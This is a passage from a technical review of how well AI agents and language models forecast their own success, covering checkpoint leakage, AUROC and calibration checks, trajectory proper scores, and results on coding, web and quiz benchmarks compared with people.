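The time-dependent ROC curves that Heagerty and colleagues introduced in 2000 are a precedent from medical statistics. They measure how well a marker, such as a blood test, separates patients who have fallen ill by a given time from those who have not. A patient can change groups as that time gets later, while the marker stays the same. An agent's attempts are instead grouped by their final outcome, which is fixed, and the prediction can change during the attempt.

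### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint at 25% of a run's length can't be located until the run is over. If a predictor receives the first ten turns, the full run must last about forty. Where long runs tend to fail, the number of turns the predictor receives is therefore a clue to the outcome that no monitor could have had at the time.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this look-ahead leakage in Automata, a published failure predictor that they rebuilt from its description. On runs of a coding agent, Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint. Its AUROC was 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of each run, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. The final length of the run alone gave 0.614, which made it a better predictor of failure than Automata at either fixed checkpoint.

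Leakage can affect stated confidence too, even though the agent doesn't know when its run will end. Suppose an agent lowers its confidence by one point per step whatever happens, and its long runs usually fail. At the halfway mark, its long runs will have lower scores than its short ones, so AUROC will exceed 0.5. If the agent instead raised its confidence by one point per step, AUROC would be below 0.5. Curves like the one Li and colleagues drew, and the estimates Kaddour and colleagues took at set fractions of each run, usefully describe finished runs. Measuring what a monitor could achieve requires checkpoints at fixed numbers of steps or tokens.

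A different problem with fixed checkpoints is that short runs end before the later ones. In the largest data set that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, 79,929 runs reached turn 2, 63,657 reached turn 10 and 35,554 reached turn 20. A higher AUROC at turn 20 might mean that the evidence had improved, or only that the remaining runs were easier to tell apart. The researchers therefore took the 63,657 runs that reached turn 10 and scored those same runs at every earlier checkpoint. The AUROC still rose, so drop-out did not fully explain the increase. This finding applies only to runs that last at least ten turns. Li and colleagues' results have a similar limit because they left out runs with fewer than 11 steps.

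Another remedy is to keep every run in the analysis and carry its last prediction forward after it ends. The prediction scored at checkpoint 20 is then the one made at step 20 or at the end of the run, whichever comes first. Choosing it requires no information from later in the run. However, later checkpoints increasingly mix forecasts with judgements of finished work, so it helps to report how many runs are still in progress at each checkpoint.

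The third mistake is to skip the checkpoints and pool the steps of all runs into one AUROC, with each step labelled by the outcome of its run. A predictor that only counts steps can then get a high AUROC. For example, if one success takes 5 steps and one failure takes 50, there are 250 ways to pair a step from the success with a step from the failure. If the predictor gives earlier steps higher scores, the success's step scores higher in 235 pairs and ties in 5, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

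Hathidara computed this depth-only baseline for a small model doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Over all steps pooled, the step counter scored 0.817 and the agent's stated confidence only 0.740. In the first three steps, where position gives little information, the counter fell to 0.499 and confidence scored 0.689. When Hathidara compared only runs of the same task, the counter still scored higher, at 0.750 against 0.651 for confidence. Hathidara's stricter measure, depth-matched AUROC, compares runs of the same task at the same step number. The counter ties on every such pair and so scores exactly 0.5, while the agent's confidence scored 0.633.

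The step number is legitimate information, since a run that hasn't finished after forty steps may well fail. But a simple counter provides the same information, so an agent's self-prediction should get credit only for what it adds to the step number. Pooling steps across runs also changes the base rate, because long failures contribute more steps than short successes. Hathidara's agent succeeded in 20% of its runs, but only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs.

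### Two checks on a fixed set of runs

Tracking the same runs across checkpoints lets evaluators test the predictions against two rules that any good forecaster must follow.

One rule concerns the mean. If the predictions at step t are calibrated, c_t = P(Z = 1 | c_t). Averaging both sides over all the runs gives

E[c_t] = E[P(Z = 1 | c_t)] = P(Z = 1)

The right-hand side is the base rate, which doesn't depend on t, so the mean of calibrated predictions must equal the base rate at every step. Individual predictions can change a lot as evidence comes in, but the increases and decreases must cancel out. If the mean drifts by more than sampling noise, the predictions at one or more steps are miscalibrated. An analyst can detect the drift without knowing any outcomes, but needs the base rate to tell which steps are wrong. A steady mean at the base rate doesn't prove calibration, because errors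 in opposite directions can cancel.

The other rule is that a forecaster's AUROC should not fall as evidence accumulates, provided it makes full use of that evidence. A forecaster can always keep its AUROC unchanged by ignoring new evidence and repeating its previous prediction, so one that uses the evidence fully should do at least as well. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that ranking runs by q_t gives the highest true-positive rate, at every false-positive rate, that any rule based on H_t can achieve. Since H_{t+1} contains H_t, every rule available at step t is still available at step t + 1. The ROC curve for q_{t+1} therefore never lies below the curve for q_t, and the area under it cannot be smaller.

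The result applies to expected AUROC, so AUROC in a sample can still fall by chance. The analyst should compare the two checkpoints on the same runs, using DeLong's method or a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. With many checkpoints, the analyst should expect an occasional false alarm. A fall too large to be chance means the forecaster has lost or misused evidence. One possible cause is that early steps are no longer in the model's context.

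The two checks detect different faults, as a small example shows. A coding agent makes 100 attempts at fixing bugs, and 40 succeed. By the first checkpoint, it has reproduced the bug in 50 runs, of which 32 will succeed. Of the other 50, 8 will succeed. By the second checkpoint, one early test has passed in 25 runs in each group. Where the agent had reproduced the bug, 20 of the 25 runs that passed the test succeed, and so do 12 of the 25 that failed it. Where it had not reproduced the bug, 6 of the 25 runs that passed the test succeed, and so do 2 of the 25 that failed it.

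Three forecasters begin by giving every run 40%:

- The full-record forecaster reports q_t. It gives 64% or 16% at the first checkpoint, then 80%, 48%, 24% or 8% at the second.
- The rising forecaster puts the runs in the same order but becomes more confident as the work goes on. It gives 80% or 40%, then 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.
- The latest-event forecaster also gives 64% or 16% at the first checkpoint. At the second it considers only the test, and gives 52% to the runs that passed and 28% to those that failed, which are the correct success rates for those two groups.

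| Forecaster | Measure | Start | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Mean prediction | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| | AUROC | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Rising | Mean prediction | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| | AUROC | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Latest event | Mean prediction | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| | AUROC | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

The rising forecaster fails the check on the mean but passes the check on AUROC. The latest-event forecaster does the opposite. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated at every checkpoint, so the ECE at each one would be zero, but it discards the more informative of its two observations.

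A finer version of the first check would also catch this. For a forecaster that reports q_t, the expected value of the next prediction always equals the current prediction, which makes q_t a martingale. The mean prediction must therefore stay constant within any group of runs chosen by their earlier predictions. The latest-event forecaster gave 50 runs 64% at the first checkpoint, but those runs average 40% at the second, as do the runs it had given 16%. Both changes were predictable, so the forecaster was discarding information from the first checkpoint.

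Both checks require a set of runs chosen without using information from later turns. Suppose 40% of all runs succeed, but only 20% of those that reach turn 10 do. A calibrated forecaster with no evidence at turn 1 gives every run a 40% chance. On the runs that reach turn 10, its mean prediction will fall from 40% to 20%, even though it was calibrated at both turns. Using a fixed group of long runs removes drop-out from an AUROC curve, but it makes the check on the mean invalid, and the AUROC rule isn't guaranteed to hold for that group either. Including all runs, and carrying each run's last prediction forward after it ends, keeps both checks valid.

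Li and colleagues report the figures needed for the first check. Their agents' mean confidence was 77% at the halfway mark and 65% at the end, and 31% of the runs succeeded. The halfway mark depends on a run's final length, so the 12-point fall alone is not a clean test. The end of a run doesn't have this problem, and mean confidence there was still 34 points too high. The reported ECEs, 0.463 halfway and 0.342 at the end, match the gaps between mean confidence and success rate almost exactly. That can happen only if confidence was too high in nearly every bin, so the agents were overconfident across the whole range of their predictions.

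### The trajectory proper score

The checks can expose a fault, but they don't grade a whole sequence of predictions. For that, Raghu and colleagues propose the trajectory proper score, or TPS:

TPS = Σ w_t × S(c_t, z)

Here z is the outcome of the run, S scores one prediction against it, and the weights w_t are positive numbers that add up to 1. S has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. Higher scores are better here, so one choice for S is the Brier score with a minus sign, −(c_t − z)². Another is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A prediction of 0.8 earns log 0.8 if the run succeeds and log 0.2 if it fails.

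The Brier score gives a simple example of why TPS rewards honesty at every step. Given the prefix at step t, the expected squared error is (c_t − q_t)² + q_t(1 − q_t). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when c_t = q_t. Every weight is positive, so misreporting at any step worsens the expected score. This holds even though successive predictions in a run are closely related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

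The default weights favour early steps, where a warning is most useful:

w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

T is the number of steps. The three predictions in the example have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The Brier version of TPS gives −0.209 to the full-record forecaster, −0.218 to the latest-event forecaster and −0.253 to the rising forecaster. Stating the base rate of 40% throughout would score −0.240. The rising forecaster ranks the runs as well as any forecaster could, but someone who took its probabilities literally would do better using the base rate.

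Other evaluations of agents reduce each run's sequence of predictions to one number, such as the last, mean or lowest prediction, and then compute ECE or the Brier score from it. Raghu and colleagues show what each method fails to measure. The ECE version, Trajectory-ECE, doesn't measure resolution, so applying it to final predictions can't distinguish the forecaster that uses the full record from the one that uses only the latest event.

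A collapsed Brier score can reward dishonesty. Suppose the score uses the average prediction, and a run's true chance of success is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second, with equal probability. An honest forecaster's predictions average 60% or 40%, which is 10 points from the best final estimate in both cases. A forecaster that says 50% and then exaggerates to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, which matches the best final estimate. Its expected squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.22 for the honest forecaster. Using the lowest prediction has a similar flaw, because a forecaster can start at 100% and let the second prediction determine the score. Using the last prediction doesn't penalize honesty, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest earlier, when an operator could still intervene.

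TPS has a weakness when runs differ in length. The proof assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, but in the experiments Raghu and colleagues calculate them from each run's final length. The first prediction gets a weight of 2/(T + 1), which is 0.33 in a run of 5 steps and 0.04 in a run of 50. If half the runs succeed in 5 steps and half fail after 50, the correct first prediction is 50%, but the prediction with the best expected score is 89%, because the first prediction counts 8.5 times as much in the successful runs. The score therefore has look-ahead leakage too. Weights that depended only on the step number would avoid this but give long runs more influence.

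The experiments used one model, Gemma 4 31B, which alternated between reasoning and actions. The clearest comparison comes from 201 finished runs on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The model succeeded in 44% of these runs, but its stated confidence was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling changed these values to 33%, 34% and 47%. AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.623 to 0.611, and it changed only because the researchers fitted a separate curve to each half of the runs and applied each curve to the other half. The log version of TPS rose from −6.35 to −0.68, an improvement of about 43 standard errors.

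The log score exaggerates the contrast between the raw and recalibrated predictions. It gives an infinite penalty to a prediction of 100% for a run that fails, so the analyst has to cap the prediction. At 0.999999, the cap in the researchers' calibration procedure, the penalty for each such prediction is 13.8. Brier penalties cannot exceed 1, and recalibration changed the Brier score from −0.543 to −0.243. Under both rules, the raw predictions were far worse than stating the base rate each time, which has a Brier score of −0.247, and the recalibrated ones were barely better.

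The researchers tested stated confidence and four signals based on token probabilities, on Tau2-Bench and two sets of questions that need several steps of reasoning. After recalibration, the best signal in each set beat the base rate by only about 0.01 on the log score. A difference this small could depend on the length-based weights, but the much larger change on Tau2-Bench could not. The recalibration used the same curve for every step, so it couldn't correct a drift during the run. A more flexible method might extract more from the same signals.

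### Runs that stop before an outcome

Many runs reach a limit on steps or cost before they succeed or fail. Researchers often drop these runs for lack of a label, although they are likely to be the hard ones. Raghu and colleagues instead replace the missing outcome with its probability. If q is the chance that the stopped run would have succeeded had it continued, each earlier prediction gets the score

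q × S(c_t, 1) + (1 − q) × S(c_t, 0)

For example, if q is 0.3 and the agent had said 60%, the Brier version gives −(0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36), or −0.30. The score still rewards honesty if the stop gives no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the prefix. A limit set in advance should meet that condition. But estimating q means continuing each stopped run many times, which largely defeats the purpose of a limit.

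The practical shortcut is to set q to zero and count every stopped run as a failure. This changes the target from the probability of eventual success to the probability of success before the limit. If an operator will stop the agent after 30 steps, she needs the probability of success within those 30 steps, so the shortcut is exact.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop with a limit of 30 steps, the treatment of unfinished runs determined whether the predictions scored better or worse than always predicting 50%, which gives a log score of −0.693. Of the 308 runs in the main analysis, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit. The model's mean stated confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Recalibrated confidence scored −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 when the researchers included the unfinished runs as failures. The score rose even though the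 agent had not become better at predicting, because its recalibrated confidence was low on average and the change added 145 runs on which low confidence counted as correct.

Another 192 of the original 500 runs ended because the agent produced output that the software couldn't read. Raghu and colleagues excluded these, reasoning that malformed output is a sign of trouble and so breaks the condition on stops. This is consistent with the theory, but it removes 38% of the runs, and a user would regard all of those as failures. Raghu and colleagues also rule out runs that a monitor stops because failure looks likely. Counting those as failures would make the monitor's predictions correct by definition, even for runs that would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

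## How well do models predict success before they start?

A forecast made before an attempt can be based only on the task and what the model has learned about its own abilities. It can distinguish tasks the model usually completes from those it usually doesn't, but it can't show which of several attempts at the same task will fail, because they all start from the same point.

### Forecasts for 1,140 programming exercises

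Barkan and colleagues tested such forecasts on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python exercises. Each exercise describes a function, lists the libraries it needs and gives an example of its use. The model must write the function, and test cases check whether it works.

For each exercise, the researchers asked the model for a forecast and a solution in separate prompts, so that the forecast could not influence the attempt. In the forecast prompt, they told the model not to solve the exercise and to reply with only a percentage for how likely it was to solve it correctly in a single attempt. They also warned that the model might have to solve the problem later, and that failure would then be "a very costly mistake". They wanted to encourage careful estimates without telling the models outright to avoid overconfidence. In the other prompt, they asked only for the function.

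The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast higher than the share of exercises it solved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5.

Barkan and colleagues chart each model's results without printing the values, but an earlier analysis gives an idea of their size. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, July 2025) weights the exercises so that GPT-4.1 would solve half of them, and supposes that the model earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. It should therefore accept any exercise that it has a better than even chance of solving. GPT-4.1 put its chances above even on every exercise, so it would accept them all and earn nothing on average. If someone who knew the results chose the best possible cut-off for its estimates, it would earn about $0.10 per exercise.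 It would earn $0.50 per exercise if it knew in advance which ones it would solve and accepted only those.

The $0.10 also limits how high GPT-4.1's AUROC can be. In this set-up, the average profit is half the gap between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, so the ROC curve never rises more than about 0.2 above the diagonal. Even a curve that stayed 0.2 above the diagonal until it reached the top of the chart would have an AUROC of only 0.68. GPT-4.1's forecasts therefore contained only a little information about which exercises it could solve.

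A good forecaster can have a low AUROC. Each model attempted each exercise once, and a model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each exercise in one half of the set and a 20% chance for each in the other half, and its forecasts match those chances exactly. It will still fail some of the easier exercises and solve some of the harder ones, so its expected AUROC is 0.80. If the true chances were closer together, even exact forecasts would have a lower expected AUROC.

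A related concern in the July post is that BigCodeBench may be a "low contrast" collection, in which it is intrinsically hard to tell easier exercises from harder ones. The results suggest that the exercises do differ a lot in difficulty. When Barkan and colleagues assembled tasks for their next experiment, they found 271 exercises that every model tested by then had solved and 193 that every model had failed, together 41% of the collection. The difference may still be hard to see from the description alone, for example if the tests check a detail that the description mentions only in passing.

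This agreement among the models also affects how to interpret the AUROC. With one attempt per exercise, the AUROC is entirely what Hathidara calls between-task AUROC, so a model could score well just by recognizing exercises that are hard for any model.

### Do more capable models make better forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by capability, measured as their average score on four benchmarks, and expected the more capable ones to forecast better. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

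Overconfidence may have fallen simply because the models solved more exercises, which reduces overconfidence even if their forecasts stay the same. The capability ranking includes the BigCodeBench score itself, which makes this explanation more likely. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and GPT models also became more capable without showing the trend. But without separate figures for the changes in forecasts and success rates, the trend is weak evidence that Claude models became better at predicting their own success.

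The evidence that AUROC rises with capability is weaker. The July analysis covered five models in each family and ran three simulations of how an AI system might use its forecasts. More capable models did better only in the Claude family, and only in the simulation that depended on calibration. The simulations that depended on how well the forecasts separated solvable from unsolvable exercises, which is what AUROC measures, showed no trend in any family. The later paper, which added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, reports a trend of improving AUROC among the Claude models, but a trend across a few models from one company could easily change with the next release.

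Weaker models sometimes forecast their own success better than stronger ones. When the July analysis used the models' probabilities without adjustment, Llama 3 70B, the least capable model tested, earned the highest profit because it was less overconfident than the others. But *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports more overconfidence in less competent code models and in rare programming languages. This pattern would arise if confidence changed less than performance. For example, if the success rate drops from 80% to 40% while average confidence drops only from 85% to 75%, overconfidence rises from 5 to 35 percentage points.

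### Forecasts from models that reason first

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for these exercises because models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could otherwise have solved an exercise before forecasting success. The reply would then have been closer to P(True) than to a forecast. The prompt told the models not to solve the exercise, but experimenters can't check whether a model complied if its reasoning is hidden.

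As a result, the models had to give a percentage immediately, without first writing down which library might cause trouble or which edge cases the tests might cover. People usually think about a job before estimating its difficulty, and so do reasoning models in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show how well models would forecast if they could think about the job without doing it.

Switching off reasoning may also have increased the measured overconfidence. The models apparently attempted the exercises without reasoning too, which would make them less capable than usual, but the forecasting prompt mentioned only that they had a single attempt, not that reasoning would be off. A model that estimated its usual chances would therefore have been too optimistic. This can't be the main cause, however, because the models that never reason in hidden text were also overconfident. In the next experiment,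 the prompt said that the attempt would involve no chain of thought (written-out reasoning), and every model still overestimated its chances.

How strictly to define "in advance" depends on the purpose of the forecast. If the forecast is meant to save the time and computation of an attempt, the model can reason first, as long as the reasoning takes much less of both than the attempt would. A minute of reasoning is short enough before a two-hour software repair but not before a one-minute exercise. Researchers could report how many tokens a model generates before its forecast and how many it needs for the attempt. They could also test forecasts after different amounts of reasoning to measure how much accuracy each increase adds.

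Letting models reason evidently doesn't remove their overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues let some models reason on longer software repairs, and those models predicted success no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues also found systematic overconfidence when the agent estimating success could read the code but not run it.

### Asking with and without an answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answering questions first changes how confident a model is. The study gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level, with ten questions in each prompt. In one condition, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only read the questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly,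 and a separate prompt collected its answers.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over the three subjects at each level.

| Model | Estimate | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | With answers | 9.8 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| | Without answers | 10.1 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | With answers | 35.2 | 30.6 | 50.2 |
| | Without answers | 15.9 | 9.4 | 16.1 |
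| Llama 3 70B | With answers | 15.8 | 19.7 | 38.6 |
| | Without answers | 14.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 |

On expert questions, all three models were much better calibrated when they gave their confidence without answering first. The paper reports that this cut GPT-4o's average expected calibration error by 58.4% compared with an ordinary confidence prompt, but the results by subject show that this figure belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet. The reduction for GPT-4o was about 43%.

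Estimating without answering didn't help everywhere. On college biology, it raised Llama 3 70B's ECE from 5.0 to 17.1. The model got 90% of the questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 10 of the 17.1 points, and the model must have underestimated itself on some of the quizzes.

Lower estimates would reduce ECE on hard questions even if they were unrelated to difficulty, but Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates did follow difficulty to some extent. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. The model got 26.7% of the expert physics questions right with an ECE of 16.7, so its average estimate there was at most 43.4%. On college biology it got 89.3% right with an ECE of 17.1, so its average estimate was at least 72.2%. Its average estimate was therefore at least 28.8 points higher in biology, where its accuracy was 62.6 points higher. These subject averages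 don't show whether a model can tell which individual questions it will miss, and Xu and colleagues report no AUROC.

The researchers suggest that producing the answers dominates the model's processing, so it falls back on a typical level of confidence. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it directly. A second experiment shows that other parts of the prompt can easily change the stated confidence. A model stated higher confidence when told to act as an expert than when told to act as a layman, though its accuracy was similar.

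### Are people any better?

People also misjudged their scores in data that Moore and Healy published in 2008, underestimating them on easy quizzes and overestimating them on hard ones. Moore and Healy attribute this to uncertainty, because people who aren't sure how hard a quiz is will guess a score closer to the middle than their true one, which is too low if the quiz is easy and too high if it is hard. Xu and colleagues compared their models with these data and found the same pattern, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. They couldn't obtain the original quizzes, so the people and the models answered different questions.

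In one study from *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 164 people and two models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, played a game like Pictionary, guessing what quick sketches depicted. Each model played 30 times. After five practice sketches with feedback, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

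| | Forecast | Actual score | Estimate afterwards | Average error of forecast | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |

ChatGPT's forecasts had half the average error of people's but were just as biased, since both groups overestimated their scores by 0.7 sketches on average. People's average error was larger because their errors varied more. The 164 people differed in skill and optimism, while the 30 ChatGPT games came from one model, whose forecasts and scores varied less. A fairer comparison would need many games from each person, or many different models.

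After the game, people's estimates became more accurate, while both models' estimates became much worse. Gemini was the more extreme case. It forecast that it would identify ten of 20 sketches, identified about one, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models lack this kind of evidence. Xu and colleagues also found that confidence was higher after answering than before.

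The study provides less evidence about discrimination before an attempt, because its AUROCs come from confidence ratings that each player gave after guessing a sketch. They were similar for people (0.79), ChatGPT (0.76) and Gemini (0.74). Barkan and colleagues cite these figures as comparable to their own, although their models rated exercises before attempting them. A person who has seen the sketch and chosen an answer has more information than a model that has only read a description of a function.

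In two other studies by Cash and colleagues, people and models predicted real events, then rated their confidence before the events took place. Over ten weeks of American football, 502 people expected 58.7% of their picks to be right, and 60.6% were. ChatGPT-3.5, tested for nine of those weeks, estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%. Both estimates were close on average, but the AUROCs were only 0.52 for people and 0.55 for ChatGPT-3.5, so confidence hardly distinguished the right picks from the wrong ones. For the 2024 Oscars, ChatGPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.58 for people, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the best calibration but only matched people on AUROC. It is hard to rank people and models in general because the results vary so much between tasks.

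The BigCodeBench programming results can't be compared with human performance because Barkan and colleagues did not test people. They note that doing so on long coding tasks would cost far more than it did for trivia and sketches. Programmers might find it just as hard to predict from a description which functions a given model will get wrong, or even which ones they would get wrong themselves.

### Newer models

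None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. The newest models in the BigCodeBench experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in the second half of 2025 and ran without reasoning. Xu and colleagues used models from 2024. Recent papers can also use older models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) also uses BigCodeBench, but it tests four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which solved between 6.5% and 23.8% of the benchmark's tasks.

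The older results are a weak basis for predicting how the newest models would do. Cash and colleagues collected data over two years and found overconfidence across successive versions of the chatbots, according to Carnegie Mellon University's article on their work, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Results may also differ by kind of task. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary report on more recent models, finds that they can assess their own knowledge and act on the assessment, but that this ability differs between factual and reasoning questions.

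Repeating the BigCodeBench experiment on stronger models could give a misleading result. A model that solved 98% of the exercises could be overconfident by at most two percentage points, even if it could not predict which ones it would fail. It would also fail only about 23 exercises, too few to estimate AUROC precisely. A fair test would need tasks that these models still often fail, preferably ones too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

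### Forecasts of time and cost

Someone deciding whether to start an agent also needs to know how long it will take and how much it will cost. Barkan, Xu, Cash and their colleagues asked models to predict their chances of success or number of correct answers, which a model could do well while badly misjudging the work involved. Barkan and colleagues partly addressed cost on longer software repairs by giving each model 70 tool calls and asking for its chance of success within that limit. A low estimate might reflect a prediction that the model would not find the fix at all, or that it would need more than 70 calls.

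Asking separately for the expected number of calls would distinguish these cases, but the answers would need different scoring. AUROC and the Brier score, as used here, apply to an outcome that either happens or doesn't. For a number of calls, tokens or minutes, researchers could measure the average error, or ask for a range and count how often the true figure falls inside it. They would also have to decide how to treat failed runs, because an agent that gives up after five calls has made few calls but hasn't completed the repair.

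## Do the predictions improve as the task proceeds?

An agent that has read the code, tried a fix and seen an error message has more evidence about its chances than at the start. If it uses this evidence well, its AUROC should rise during the run, or at least not fall, and its average prediction should stay at the base rate. Three studies have followed predictions through long runs. Most models' predictions improved little or not at all on software repairs. On web research, predictions improved a great deal, but almost entirely at the last step.

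### A forecast after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict better as they became familiar with a task. They tested this on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent receives a bug report for an open-source Python project and edits the project's code to fix the bug.

The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 twice because they ran it with and without reasoning. After each tool call, they told the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used and asked for an estimate. After the agent submitted its work, they told it the tests were about to run and asked for a final estimate. If a run ended early, they carried its last prediction forward, so the AUROC at each step covers every task.

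All ten models were overconfident throughout. GPT-4o, the weakest, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first tool call for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. With 499 tasks, a gain of 0.1 would probably have been detectable, so the other six most likely gained less than that. The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse.

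In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The researchers attribute this to confidence rising faster on tasks the model went on to solve than on tasks it went on to fail. This difference separated successes from failures at first, but the separation shrank as confidence on the failed tasks kept rising.

As an invented example, suppose a model initially gives itself a 70% chance of success on the tasks it will solve and 65% on the tasks it will fail. After ten calls, these estimates are 90% and 70%, and after fifty, both are 95%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20 and then disappears, so the model's confidence no longer gives even the little information it gave at the start about which tasks it will solve.

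This account describes how the AUROC fell but does not explain why confidence rose on failing runs. The agent may treat completed work as a sign of success, so an edit that runs without an error could raise its confidence whether or not the edit addresses what the hidden tests check. The agent could also see all its earlier estimates, which may have made it less likely to lower them.

The final estimate suggests that the Sonnet models had information they weren't using. Several of them improved their AUROC significantly when they reflected on the work they had submitted, although they had received almost no new evidence since the last tool call. But the question had also changed, from whether the agent would eventually fix the fault, which it was asked during the run, to whether the edits it had made were correct. Asking the agent to assess its existing edits partway through a run would show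 whether the change of question accounts for the improvement.

### Before, during and after 100 harder repairs

Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent for each estimate, so no estimator was influenced by its own earlier estimates. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes 107 lines across four files on average. The table shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, and their average.

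| Model (success rate) | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | Mean estimate | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | Mean estimate | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
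| | Mean estimate | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, but none of the differences is statistically significant. A real decline would be surprising, because the later estimator had access to the same task and code as well as the finished patch. The 95% intervals are wide. GPT's was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

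Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the earlier estimate was better for all three models. If the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight, and these comparisons weren't independent, since all three models worked on the same 100 tasks. The results are better evidence that seeing the patch did not help much than that it made the estimates worse.

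If the drop is real, it is probably because a tidy patch looks convincing. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent needed the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine and had no reference to look it up in. The estimator that saw the patch assessed the logic as sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The researchers picked this one example, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

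The two estimates may also contain different information. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the two for each task, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, above either estimate alone. For Gemini it stayed at 0.51. They tried three ways of combining the estimates on three models, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

Average confidence fell during the run. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet", and it affected 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. The drop did little to show which runs would fail, because average confidence on successes and failures stayed within five percentage points. Claude's confidence fell more on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

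Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints, Claude's estimates became better calibrated (ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.21) but worse at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail (AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52). The average estimate moved closer to the 27% success rate, from far above it to ten points below. Someone who tracked only ECE would have concluded that Claude was learning from the run.

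Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes the rise could be chance.

Claude's average estimate rebounded from 17% with three-quarters of the run complete to 61% once the patch was finished. A calibrated forecaster's average can't move like that. However, the estimator at the three-quarter mark saw the run with all its dead ends, and the researchers had told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion. The estimator at the end saw only the finished patch. Part of the fall and rebound may therefore come from these differences in material and instructions rather than from the progress of the work.

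In the two repair studies, confidence rose during the run in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested, but fell in Claude Opus 4.5, which Kaddour and colleagues tested. An agent may be more optimistic when reporting on its own work than when inspecting somebody else's unfinished work, but the studies also used different models, tasks and instructions. Their timing isn't comparable, because one counted tool calls and the other used fractions of the finished run. In both studies, a large change in confidence during a run predicted the outcome poorly.

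### Web research

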